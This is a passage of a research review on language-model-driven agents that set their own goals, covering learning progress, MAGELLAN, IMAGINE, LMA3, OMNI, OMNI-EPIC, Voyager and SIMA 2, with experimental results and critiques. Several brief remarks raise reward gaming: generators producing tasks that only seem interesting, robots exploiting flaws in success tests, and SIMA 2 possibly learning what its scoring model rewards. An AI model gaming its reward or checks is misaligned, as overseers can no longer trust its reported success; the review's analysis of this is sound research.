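The usual solution is to pool results from similar goals. CURIOUS tracks progress for each kind of goal, not each target position, but its designers defined the kinds by hand. DECSTR automatically sorts goals into five groups by order of discovery, assuming that it finds easier goals sooner. This worked as well as groups made by experts, but DECSTR had only 35 reachable goals. A group's average can also hide a goal that is improving quickly among others that are not, and tracking each group separately does not capture any benefit that practice in one group brings to another.

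### MAGELLAN: predicting one's own progress

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the groups with a learned prediction. Its agent is a small language model, with 248 million parameters, that acts in Little-Zoo, a text-only world of plants, animals and furniture. A goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with the objects in a scene. Many combinations are impossible. For example, the agent cannot grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to grow plants, plants to grow a herbivore, and a herbivore to grow a lion.

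MAGELLAN estimates learning progress in four steps.

1. The agent records each goal it attempts and whether it succeeded.
2. A separately trained copy of the language model reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of success. Training fits these predictions to the recent results.
3. The system keeps older versions of this predictor. Learning progress on a goal is the difference between the current prediction and an older one.
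4. The goal selector draws goals in proportion to this difference. The share of random choices falls from 100% to 20% during training.

MAGELLAN doesn't need 800 attempts at every goal because its predictor learns to represent similar goals in similar ways. When the agent succeeds at growing one herbivore, the predictor also raises its estimates for others, including some the agent has never tried.

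Gaven and colleagues considered four older ways of estimating progress. Two pause training at intervals to test the agent, one on every goal and the other on a sample of goals from each expert-made group. The other two use only the results of ordinary practice, one for single goals and the other for groups. Regular testing is accurate but takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, the group version ran 2,048 tests per group after every 1,000 training episodes. The team therefore left both testing methods out of the main comparison and instead added a method that chooses goals uniformly at random.

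In that comparison, the agent had 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 per goal. About 80% of the goals were impossible, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-made goal groups to reach a 90% success rate in every category. When learning progress was tracked for each goal separately, from practice alone, the agent never mastered growing carnivores.

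The predictor also worked on goals held back from training. Its average error in estimating the agent's success rate was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked single goals and 0.09 for expert-made groups. It was least accurate on goals involving carnivores, with an error of 0.30.

Expert-made groups of goals still led to faster learning than MAGELLAN. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, so a random choice among groups rarely picked an impossible goal, whereas most of MAGELLAN's random choices did. This comparison favours the groups, because the experts had told the system which goals were possible. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled environment to open-ended learning in the real world.

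Language models pose a further difficulty because they already know a lot before practice begins. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) warns that researchers can mistake this prior knowledge for learning. For example, if a system sets the agent's starting skill at a new goal to zero, but the agent succeeds 60% of the time from the outset, the system will record a lot of progress where there was none.

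*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests a different measure of progress for agents that adapt to each new task as they attempt it, based on the change in their post-adaptation performance. An agent that still starts badly but now adapts better would get credit for that improvement. The paper proposes this as future work and does not test it.

### Which learnable goals matter

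Selecting goals by learning progress is not always optimal, even when progress is measured perfectly. Pappalardo and colleagues show mathematically that always practising the goal with the most expected progress is optimal if all goals are equally important, practice on one goal has no immediate effect on the others, and practice does not change how much the agent can learn later. Goals that build on one another break the last two conditions. In Craftax, learning to collect 32 pieces of wood is a step towards collecting 64, but a selector that scores the smaller goal only by progress on that goal does not count this benefit.

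The agent also cannot use past progress to choose between goals it has never achieved. Such a goal may be impossible, or the agent may be one lucky attempt away from learning it quickly, but learning progress is zero in both cases.

Pappalardo and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with a language model's general knowledge. Before training, they used the model to estimate which goals would help with others and which the agent should master before attempting a harder one. When the only aim was to place a furnace, this raised the final success rate from 0% to 79%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain learning progress, which in this test counted progress only on the furnace and gave the other 255 goals no priority.

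The gains were smaller when all 256 goals counted equally. An agent that could reuse its learned skills as building blocks reached an average success rate of 31.3% with the language model's advice and 25.5% without it. An agent that could not reuse them learned a little faster at first but ended up at about the same level.

The language model's advice was about how to reach goals that the researchers had already marked as important. Learning progress does not measure a goal's importance. The Minecraft world of Forestier and colleagues contained a shovel that the agent could pick up and carry but served no purpose. Choosing goals by learning progress raised the median exploration of the shovel from 27% to 34%, much as it did for the pickaxe. In the robot experiments, learning progress for moving the hand stayed high throughout training, probably because the hand had so many paths to learn.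 An agent can therefore keep making progress on endless variations that are of little use. A designer who wants the agent to prefer the pickaxe to the shovel has to add another criterion, such as a language model's judgement of which goals are interesting.

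## Inventing new goals by recombining language

Learning progress helps an agent choose among the goals it has, but does not produce new ones. The agents described so far take their goals from a space a designer defined or from outcomes they have already reached. Inventing a goal, in a stronger sense, means setting one outside the range of outcomes the agent has encountered. For example, an agent that has fed animals and picked up plants, but has never grown a plant, invents a goal if it sets out to grow one.

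Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built IMAGINE, an agent that invents goals by swapping words in sentences it has received. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, they called these goals "out-of-distribution". Language models have since replaced this method, but IMAGINE is simple enough that one can trace where each goal comes from.

### Why sentences reach further than states

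Some earlier agents learned their goal space from pictures of past states. A generative network compresses the pictures into a few numbers, then turns new numbers into new pictures, which serve as goals. Because the network is trained to produce pictures like the past ones, it may generate a block in a slightly different position, but it is unlikely to generate a block inside a drawer if no past picture shows one there.

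A goal state also specifies too much. If a scene contains three red cats and the network produces a goal with a dog and a lion, the agent cannot reach that goal because it cannot turn a cat into a dog. A sentence such as "grow any plant" avoids this problem because it is met whenever at least one plant has grown, regardless of the rest of the scene. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, give the example of walking to a garden, which should count as a success whatever the colour of the sky.

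The agent can also reuse words from sentences to form new goals. If it has learned what "grow" means from animals and what "tree" means from picking up trees, it can combine them into "grow tree". The drawback is that many grammatical goals are impossible. For example, "grow red lamp" is as well formed as "grow red lion", but lamps can't grow.

### How IMAGINE works

IMAGINE controls a hand in Playground, a flat simulated world. Each scene has three objects, drawn from ten kinds each of animal, plant and furniture, plus water and food. Animals grow if the hand brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. The agent can achieve 256 goals, all beginning with "go", "grasp" or "grow".

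A simulated social partner, a short program that stands in for a parent, describes what the agent has done. It can describe 192 of the goals but never mentions the other 64, which Colas and colleagues kept for testing. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The agent picks a goal sentence. The partner sets up a scene with the object the sentence names, adds water or food if the goal is to grow something, and fills the remaining places with random objects.
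2. The agent acts. At the end, the partner lists every outcome on its list that has come true, such as "you grasp red cat". The agent drops the "you" and adds the rest to its known goals.
3. The agent trains its goal-achievement function, a classifier that takes a sentence and a scene and answers yes or no. The partner's descriptions serve as examples of yes, and known goals that the partner left out serve as examples of no.
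4. The agent looks for pairs of known goals that differ by one word. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" show that "grasp" and "grow" can fill the same slot. It then swaps them in other sentences, so that "grasp green tree" gives "grow green tree".
5. The agent relabels old attempts with known and imagined goals, scores them with the classifier and updates its policy.

The partner gives no instructions or rewards and never says that a tree has grown, so when the agent tries to grow one, only the classifier can judge whether it has succeeded. The classifier has to generalize from what it has learned about growing animals and grasping trees. Colas and colleagues tested it using the F1 score, which is 1 for a classifier that makes no mistakes. It scored 0.98 on goals the partner describes and 0.64 on the held-out ones, so an agent practising imagined goals learns from a rather unreliable reward.

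### What imagination added

Agents that imagined goals succeeded in 76% of attempts at the held-out goals, compared with 51% for agents that practised only goals the partner had described. With ten runs of each, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, 48 of the 64 held-out goals are about growing plants or "living things", so the average mostly reflects one kind of generalisation.

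Swapping words cannot extend the agent's vocabulary. The partner never used the word "flower", so the agent could not imagine any of the eight goals that contain it, and imagination did not help with them.

The gain also depended on the design of the policy. IMAGINE's policy applies the same small network to each object and adds up the results, so what it learns about one object carries over to others. Colas and colleagues compared this with a flat policy, which takes in the whole scene at once. On held-out goals, the flat policy succeeded at 15% of attempts with imagination and 17% without. It was a poor learner overall, succeeding at only 40% of attempts on described goals, against 95% for the usual policy. An agent seems to benefit from imagined goals only if it can already transfer some of its skill to them.

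Most of the imagined goals are impossible. Swapping words in the 192 described goals produces 136 new sentences, of which 56 are among the held-out goals. Colas and colleagues put the share of achievable goals at 45%, although 56 out of 136 is 41%. The other sentences are either ungrammatical, such as "grasp red blue thing", or make sense but cannot be done, such as "grow red lamp".

Several variants of the method show what makes an imagined goal useful.

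- **Only achievable goals:** an agent that imagined exactly the 64 held-out goals did no better on them than one that swapped words.
- **Half as many goals:** dropping half of the imagined sentences at random still left a clear gain. The agent also improved on held-out goals that it had not imagined but that resembled ones it had.
- **More nonsense:** when random strings of words doubled the number of useless goals, the gain was no longer statistically significant.
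- **Only random strings:** these brought no gain in generalisation. The improvement therefore does not come merely from adding noise to training.

Even random strings used as goals made agents explore more, measured by how often they did things on the held-out list, whether or not they were trying to. A strange goal can make an agent behave unusually even if the agent learns nothing about that goal.

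### Watering plants and feeding furniture

The partner tells the agent when it has made an animal grow, but never says that plants can grow. Before the agent has imagined any goals, it responds to a request to grow a plant as it would for an animal, bringing food or water about equally often. Once it starts to set such goals for itself, it brings water more and more often. For goals that begin with "grow", the classifier's output depends mainly on whether the object has changed size. Food doesn't change a plant's size and so brings no reward, while water makes the plant grow. The agent learns that plants grow with water by practising a goal it invented.

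Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain why this practice is necessary. Goals can be combined, but combining the behaviours learned for each one does not generally achieve the new goal. They imagine a rat that has learned two curved paths to a large cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. The average of the two paths leads straight to the large cheese and misses both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to plan again for the combined goal. IMAGINE's word swaps likewise supply only the new goal, and the agent has to learn by trial how to achieve it.

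The same word swaps lead the agent to carry food and water to lamps, doors and sofas. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child trying to feed a doll, and count it as good exploration because a human observer would see it as purposeful. Trying to grow furniture is sensible at first for an agent that has seen animals grow and does not know that furniture can't. It stops being sensible after repeated failures, but IMAGINE has no mechanism for abandoning goals it never achieves.

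IMAGINE picks a known goal half the time and an imagined goal the other half, and does not track its progress on either. If it draws evenly from its 136 imagined goals, about 30% of its attempts go to goals it can never achieve, such as growing lamps. An agent that selected goals by learning progress would soon drop most of these, because its success rate on them would never change. Colas and colleagues recommend selecting imagined goals this way in future work. Their agent with half as many imagined goals explored the held-out interactions more than the standard version did, probably because it practised each goal more. MAGELLAN, by Gaven and colleagues, later provided a way to select by learning progress from large sets of goals expressed in language.

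### Where the drive is

An agent driven by learning progress has a formula that makes some goals worth setting. In IMAGINE, which has no such formula, the partner's descriptions, the grammar and the rule for picking goals together serve as the drive, and the researchers wrote all three.

The partner's choice of what to describe probably matters most. Sigaud and colleagues point out that by describing some interactions and not others, a partner guides which goals the agent learns to represent. In Playground, the hand might push a lamp into a corner or circle a cat, but the partner has no sentence for either, so neither becomes a goal.

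Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, measured how much it matters which outcomes the partner points out. Their agent acted in a simulated kitchen described entirely in text. Its goals were phrases such as "a substance called water", and it achieved a goal when the phrase appeared word for word in the description of the room. The partner pointed out only 14 outcomes, most of them steps towards boiling or freezing water. With this partner, the agent averaged 71.9 on the 14 goals. A similar agent that received no descriptions from a partner scored 4.2.

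An agent whose partner described everything scored 0 on a test of 14 goals that someone else had chosen. It collected about 50,000 goals, many of them about containers inside other containers, and almost never practised the 14 in the test. The team stopped these runs halfway, and an agent with so many goals was always likely to do badly on such a test. But the result also shows how strongly the partner's selection determines what the agent learns.

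Which goals the agent pursued mattered less. When the team added 100 impossible goals that named nonexistent substances, the average score was 67.7, not significantly different from 71.9. Nearly nine in ten of the agent's goals were impossible, but pursuing them still led it to do varied things, and the partner told it which of these were worth remembering.

The agent's goals also depend on the grammar and the rule for picking among them. In IMAGINE, the agent treats every sentence that a word swap can produce as equally worth trying. If this counts as a drive, it is a drive to try whatever the agent can say but has not yet been told it has done. An explicit criterion for choosing goals can work better. In the simulated kitchen, choosing goals of intermediate difficulty raised the average score from 77.8 to 87.3 for agents that otherwise explored in the same way, and the scores varied less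 from run to run.

But IMAGINE tries to grow plants even though its partner never describes a growing plant. Leaving an outcome out of the descriptions does not stop an agent from pursuing it if other descriptions supply the words. All the parts of these goals still come from the partner, but Sigaud and colleagues think the agent gains a kind of individuality because it can set goals the partner never mentioned.

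IMAGINE can also work when the partner is present much less often. With a partner in a random 10% of episodes, agents with imagination did about as well on held-out goals as agents that had a constant partner but no imagination. With a partner in only the first 10% of episodes, they did better than those agents. These comparisons are based on five runs each.

Other partners propose goals instead of describing outcomes. Sigaud and colleagues discuss a block-stacking agent, GANGSTR, whose tutor suggests a goal at the edge of what the agent has discovered, then another just beyond it. The researchers varied how often the tutor chose the goal, from no episodes to all of them, and a moderate share worked best.

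### LMA3: a language model as the partner

Word-swapping works in Playground because its grammar is tiny. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) note in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* that in a simulated kitchen, word-swapping would produce either goals already on a simple list or nonsense such as "open the parsley". Their agent, LMA3, uses an early version of ChatGPT for three jobs that IMAGINE divided between the partner, the word swaps and the classifier.

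First, the language model labels each attempt afterwards by reading a record of everything the agent did and listing up to ten goals the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. Second, the model composes new goals. It receives up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached, proposes a new goal and breaks it down into two to four of those. For example, it broke down serving a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair into frying the potato, cooking the apple and putting both on the chair. Third, the model scores the attempt by rereading the record and deciding whether the agent achieved the goal, each of its parts and each of the labelled goals.

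Because the model reads the whole record, it can score goals that depend on the order of events, such as moving an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. IMAGINE's classifier cannot score such goals because it compares only the start and end of an attempt. More generally, Abel and Ho discuss how rewards that depend only on the latest state cannot express every way of dividing an agent's possible strategies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

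In 10,000 attempts of 25 steps each, LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions, including "waste food" and tidying the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer. This number overstates the variety, because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two goals. Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 goals that people might care about in this kitchen, without showing them to the agent. An error-free program then searched LMA3's memory and found action sequences that achieved 98% of these 69 goals.

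This is good evidence that the agent came across useful skills, but weak evidence that it learned in any deeper sense. The kitchen was identical at the start of every attempt, and the agent stored the shortest sequence of actions that had reached each goal, so it would probably have failed if someone had moved the knife. Colas and colleagues chose this simple method to keep costs down while they studied how goals arise. Even so, the experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT and cost about $4,400.

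The composing step, which looks most like invention, contributed little. A version of LMA3 that only labelled its attempts and repeated goals it had already found also reached 98% of the 69 goals. Composing made the agent's goals only slightly more varied. Nearly all the composed goals were recipes that differed in their ingredients or in a property such as being colourful. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen, which offers little to do besides cooking.

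Changing the eleven example descriptions in the labelling prompt had a larger effect. When Colas and colleagues replaced plain ones, such as "roast a white onion", with more elaborate ones, such as "use the oven for the second time", the variety of goals rose and stayed higher. They write that LMA3 needs no human or engineer input, but the examples they supplied are human input.

The examples are also part of LMA3's drive. In the basic labelling prompt, the researchers ask the language model for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" in the record, and in the composing prompt they ask for a "new, interesting, or creative goal". They did not define these words, relying instead on what the model had learned from human text, which they describe as a crude model of human interests. In IMAGINE, by contrast, the researchers had to list the outcomes worth describing one by one.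 LMA3 does not measure its own progress, but Colas and colleagues suggest adding such a measure.

### Goals that come with their own test

LMA3's weak point was its scoring. When Colas and colleagues checked 100 attempts by hand, they found that the language model had missed 9% of the successes and accepted 9% of the failures. An agent that keeps every attempt its language model scores as successful will therefore store some skills that do not work.

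One remedy is to write the goal as a program, so that the same code describes the goal and tests whether it has been achieved. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) applies this to games that people make up, such as throwing balls into a bin for points. The researchers collected such games, translated them into short programs that compute a score, and recombined the parts into new programs. Human judges could not tell the new games from human ones, as long as the new games were close in structure to existing ones. IMAGINE also recombines parts of known goals, but here each new goal includes a working test of achievement, so the agent does not have to guess what success would look like. However, the work models how people invent goals and does not provide an agent that practises them.

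Some language-model agents now invent tasks for their own training. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent first tries out the tools in its environment to see what tasks they allow. It then writes a task and a function that verifies the result, and another copy of the agent, the executor, trains on these tasks. Because the function is a program, it applies the same standard every time, but it can still test for the wrong thing.

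Writing a program to check success is harder when success has to be judged by eye. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds. One of Google's Gemini models proposes instructions that the agent can probably carry out in its current situation. Another scores the attempts, because the agent has no access to the world's internal state and no engineer has written a reward for each task. Training on these scored attempts improved the agent. As in LMA3, a phrase in a prompt sets the standard for a good goal, but here the standard is that goals be achievable rather than creative.

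*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a team of language-model agents to control a simulated robot. The agents propose their own tasks, write programs to carry them out, check each step, and work out what went wrong before trying again. They save the programs that succeed in a library, which the robot can use later on tasks that people set. The underlying language model does not change, so everything the robot learns from play is in the library.

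Language models have made goals much easier to invent than to learn. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) assumes that another system has already supplied the goals and their rewards. It addresses a later problem, when each new goal combines so many earlier ones that learning it from scratch takes too long. The agent uses a language model to break a goal into parts that a smaller network can already do reliably. Once the agent has reached the goal this way, the smaller network trains on the whole sequence of actions until it can perform it as a single skill, which the language model can then use as one step towards a harder goal.

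## Goals proposed by language models: OMNI and Voyager

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that goals should be interesting as well as learnable. They give the example of a household robot that chooses its goals by learning progress and could spend years rearranging cutlery.

OMNI used a language model to judge which goals are interesting, meaning roughly new and worthwhile. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from the same year, went further by having a language model propose every goal. Between them, the two systems used OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, but newer agents still get their goals in much the same way.

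### Why interestingness resists definition

Researchers have often tried to write a formula for interestingness, usually by rewarding novelty or diversity. Zhang and colleagues argue that such formulas fail because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty, for instance, can produce endless outcomes that differ only trivially. People can recognise an interesting problem without being able to list the properties that make it interesting.

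This also makes it hard to evaluate an agent that sets its own goals. In their survey, Colas and colleagues compare this to judging image-generating programs, which have no single correct output. Designers hope the agent will do original things they could not have predicted, so they cannot write the test in advance. Colas and colleagues cite Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros, who argued in 2016 that subjective judgement has a role in evaluating open-ended systems, which are meant to keep producing new things indefinitely.

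Colas and colleagues would ideally have people interact with a trained agent, set it goals and look for what it is good at. The proxies that researchers use to compare methods also depend on taste. One proxy counts how many interactions an agent has discovered from a list of those the experimenter finds interesting.

Stanley also co-wrote OMNI, which replaces the human judge with a language model and uses its subjective judgements during training rather than in evaluation.

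### OMNI: learnable and interesting

OMNI decides how often to practise each task in two stages. It first measures learning progress, as the gap between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate. It then gives a language model a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well and some examples of good choices. The model labels each remaining task as interesting or boring. The weight of task *i* is

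w_i = LP_i × m_i

where m_i is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. The chance of selecting a task is its share of the total weight.

If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all showed the same learning progress, the interesting tasks would get 14% of the practice without the language model and 99.4% with it.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues used 15 interesting tasks from the original game, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They created the 90 boring tasks by adding quantities, as in "collect 7 wood", and also included 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A second environment, the grid world BabyAI, had 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. GPT-3 was the judge in Crafter and GPT-4 was the judge in BabyAI.

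The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in the first two environments, or more than 60% of the time in the third, a simulated kitchen.

| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
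| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen (no fixed number) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46, although the selector steered it away from them. An agent that can make one pickaxe probably needs little extra practice to make several.

The language model's judgements worked almost as well as those of an oracle that the team built for comparison. But the Crafter experiment tests a narrow skill, because the researchers had decided that repetition was boring and GPT-3 only had to identify "collect 7 wood" as a repeat of "collect wood". In two variants, the boring tasks were combinations of interesting tasks or synonyms for them, such as "gather wood", and OMNI again did better than learning progress alone. All these boring tasks are redundant, so the experiments do not show whether a language model can tell a useful new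 skill from a useless one, like the pickaxe from the purposeless shovel in the Minecraft world of Forestier and colleagues.

In the AI2-THOR kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself and wrote a test in code for each. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up the apple, open the fridge or find the bread. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

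OMNI's large lead in the kitchen environment is hard to interpret because the other two methods got their tasks from a random generator, and most of those tasks were too difficult. The generator could produce tasks such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. OMNI may have led mainly because GPT-4 set easier tasks, rather than because it chose more interesting ones.

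Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own method too. A task generator trained to produce tasks that the language model classifies as interesting might learn to produce tasks that only seem interesting. They suggest regularly correcting the language model with human feedback, but did not try this.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well as the task

OMNI's researchers chose the worlds their agents learned in. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models write the worlds too, as Python code for a physics simulator. The learner is a simulated R2D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, which can drive, turn and jump. The system repeats five steps.

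1. A language model reads a few similar tasks from an archive of past successes and failures, and describes a new task in words.
2. A language model turns the description into code for the scene, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code does not run, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
3. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.
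4. The robot trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task it has already mastered.
5. The test decides whether the robot has succeeded. If it has not, the language model may simplify the task or change the reward. After several failures, the task goes into the archive as a failed one.

The method includes step 3 because the model in step 1 is given only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare the process to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then searching the literature to see whether it is new. They add that language models are often better at judging an idea than at coming up with a good one.

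For the task "run forward", for example, the reward might favour speed and a natural running movement to help the robot learn, while the test only measures how far it got. Because the robot never trains on the test, it has less opportunity to exploit the test's flaws.

In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. Later tasks built on earlier ones. After the robot had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the language model proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too. The robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the box.

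The tests of success were not very reliable. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the tests' results only 72.7% of the time. The robot may therefore not have mastered some of the "mastered" tasks that the system builds on.

Faldor and colleagues tested whether the archive and the judgements of interestingness mattered by removing each in turn. The generated tasks became less varied both times, in three runs of each version that skipped training and assumed the robot always succeeded. With training, the full system also had the highest count of tasks that were new, solved and interesting. But a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so this count favours a system that already uses one to select interesting tasks. The measure of variety is more independent, although it compares the tasks' descriptions and code, not what the robot learned to do.

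### Voyager: a standing directive in a prompt

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to Minecraft and let it play by writing short programs. Voyager does not train GPT-4 or any other neural network. It stores everything it learns in saved programs and lists of completed and failed tasks.

Before each task, GPT-4 receives a prompt that begins with the player's "ultimate goal", which is always to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide variety of tasks and play Minecraft better than anyone else. The prompt then lists rules for the next task. The task should be "novel and interesting" but not too hard, and it should repeat an earlier one only if the player needs more resources. GPT-4 must not suggest building a shelter, even at night, because the player should keep exploring. It must also avoid tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading.

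The second ban exists because Voyager could not check whether such tasks had succeeded. The version of GPT-4 available at the time could only read text, and the description of the player's state did not show whether a wall was in the right place. When people gave feedback on what they saw, Voyager built a house. The limits of the achievement test therefore restricted the goals the agent could set.

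Wang and colleagues call the part that picks tasks the automatic curriculum. It combines this directive with information about the player. GPT-4 receives the player's possessions, surroundings and health, the past tasks, and some questions and answers about the game generated by GPT-3.5. It reasons about what to do next and then outputs a single task, such as crafting a stone pickaxe. The researchers introduce the information gradually. Hunger and the time of day, for example, appear only after 15 completed tasks.

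GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, using basic functions that the researchers supplied for actions such as mining a block or attacking an animal. It receives any error messages and feedback from the game, such as a note that it needs seven more iron ingots, and revises the program. If the task is still unfinished after four rounds, Voyager moves on to another.

Voyager uses a separate call to GPT-4 for self-verification. GPT-4 compares the task with the player's state, judges whether the player has succeeded and, if not, suggests what to change. In one example in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the player has killed a zombie. By that standard, flesh left over from an earlier zombie would also count. Wang and colleagues report cases where GPT-4 missed a real success, such as not accepting string as evidence that the player had killed a spider.

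When a program passes, Voyager stores it in a skill library, indexed by a description of what it does. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 can use in writing a new one. A program for smelting iron, for instance, can call an earlier one for making a furnace.

### What the Voyager experiments found

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other ways of turning a language model into an agent, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. They told each of these to explore the world and get as many items as possible. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, about 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the others. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds and its first iron tool after 21, while AutoGPT needed 92 and 135. ReAct and Reflexion never made a wooden tool, and only Voyager made a diamond one, in one run out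 of three.

These differences are large, but Wang and colleagues ran each agent only three times, and they had to adapt the competitors to Minecraft themselves because those agents were designed for text-based tasks.

The team then placed the agents in a new world and gave them four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the other three agents never succeeded. The skill library mainly made Voyager faster on these tasks. Without it, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but typically needed about 26 to 36 rounds instead of 18 to 21.

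Replacing Voyager's automatic curriculum with a random one cut the number of items it found by 93%, and removing self-verification cut the number by 73%. Voyager also found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did, so its success depends largely on the underlying model's skill at programming.

The 93% figure shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal and that GPT-4 can produce a good order for Minecraft, but it is not evidence for the drive. The random curriculum drew from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before, in any order, so it might assign a diamond sword before the player had any wood. A handwritten curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, but it was a list of ten tasks that led to a single diamond, and an agent following it had little reason to find anything else. Wang and colleagues did not test a prompt without the words "novel and interesting",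 or a version that chose tasks by learning progress.

GPT-4 probably knew this order before it started to play. Wang and colleagues note that even GPT-3.5 understood the game well enough that a Minecraft encyclopaedia was optional. GPT-4's knowledge was imperfect, and it sometimes set the goal of making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. Still, if it already knew what to find and how to make it, it had less to discover than the word "exploration" suggests.

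### SIMA 2: a model that sets tasks and scores them

*SIMA 2* shows how far the approach had developed by 2025. Its agent, built by Google DeepMind, sees only the screen and plays with a simulated keyboard and mouse. It is a version of the Gemini language model trained mostly on recordings of people playing games. Without the game training, the larger Gemini Pro model succeeded at only 7.0% of the test tasks, so general knowledge was not enough for this kind of control.

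SIMA 2 can then learn without further human examples, using tasks that one Gemini model sets and another scores. The second model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted effort. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of videos. Unlike Voyager, SIMA 2 updates its neural network by training on the scored attempts. Scoring from video also allows tasks that can only be checked by sight, which Voyager had to rule out. Faldor and colleagues considered scoring from video in 2024 but found the models of the time too inaccurate.

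The researchers tested the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never played. They began with a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. The agent at first passed the threshold on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, but after several rounds of training it passed on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. However, the Gemini model that gave the scores had also provided the judgements the agent trained on, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that model rewards.

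The second test is more convincing. Gemini also set the tasks and could assign more practice on the agent's weak skills. For example, the agent had trouble with the game's crafting menu but eventually learned to use it. The researchers then gave the trained agent instructions to see how far it could advance in the game. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2. This is close to the evaluation Colas and colleagues recommend, in which people set goals for the trained agent. But the researchers had told Gemini to focus on skills that help with progress in the game, so the training targeted what the test measured.

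The agent also trained in realistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. After practising tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, it improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, which it had not practised.

SIMA 2's designers mention that the task setter could also look for tasks that are interesting to learn, but this was not its main instruction in ASKA. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) distinguishes recent systems by how they filter the problems a language model generates. Some, such as OMNI-EPIC, rely on the model's judgment of what is interesting and worth learning. Others, such as the Absolute Zero system of Zhao and colleagues, instead use programs that check the answers or rewards for attempts at the problems.

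### A sentence and a learned taste

As in LMA3, the drive in OMNI and Voyager consists of a sentence in a prompt and the judgment of the model that interprets it. OMNI still multiplies the model's rating of how interesting a task is by measured learning progress. Voyager does not measure progress, so GPT-4 uses the lists of completed and failed tasks to estimate what the player is ready for.

The most important change from a competence drive is that the content of a goal now matters. A language model can rank stacking blocks above knocking them over because it was trained on text about blocks, buildings and people, and it can reject the cutlery for the same reason.

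A drive written in words is also easy to change. *SIMA 2* notes that editing the task setter's prompt can shift the whole range of tasks. A single line can also exclude many tasks, as Voyager's two bans show.

But the designer no longer knows exactly what the drive is. Florensa and colleagues could define theirs as a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9, which anyone could check, but nobody can define as precisely what GPT-4 will classify as "novel and interesting". The model's training determines whatever the prompt leaves open, including which tasks are too dangerous to propose.

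For the same reason, replacing the model can change the drive even if the prompt stays the same. Wang and colleagues found that Voyager performed about equally well with two versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart. This is evidence only about small updates, and they compared how much the agent achieved, not which goals it set.

### Open-ended goals or recycled preferences

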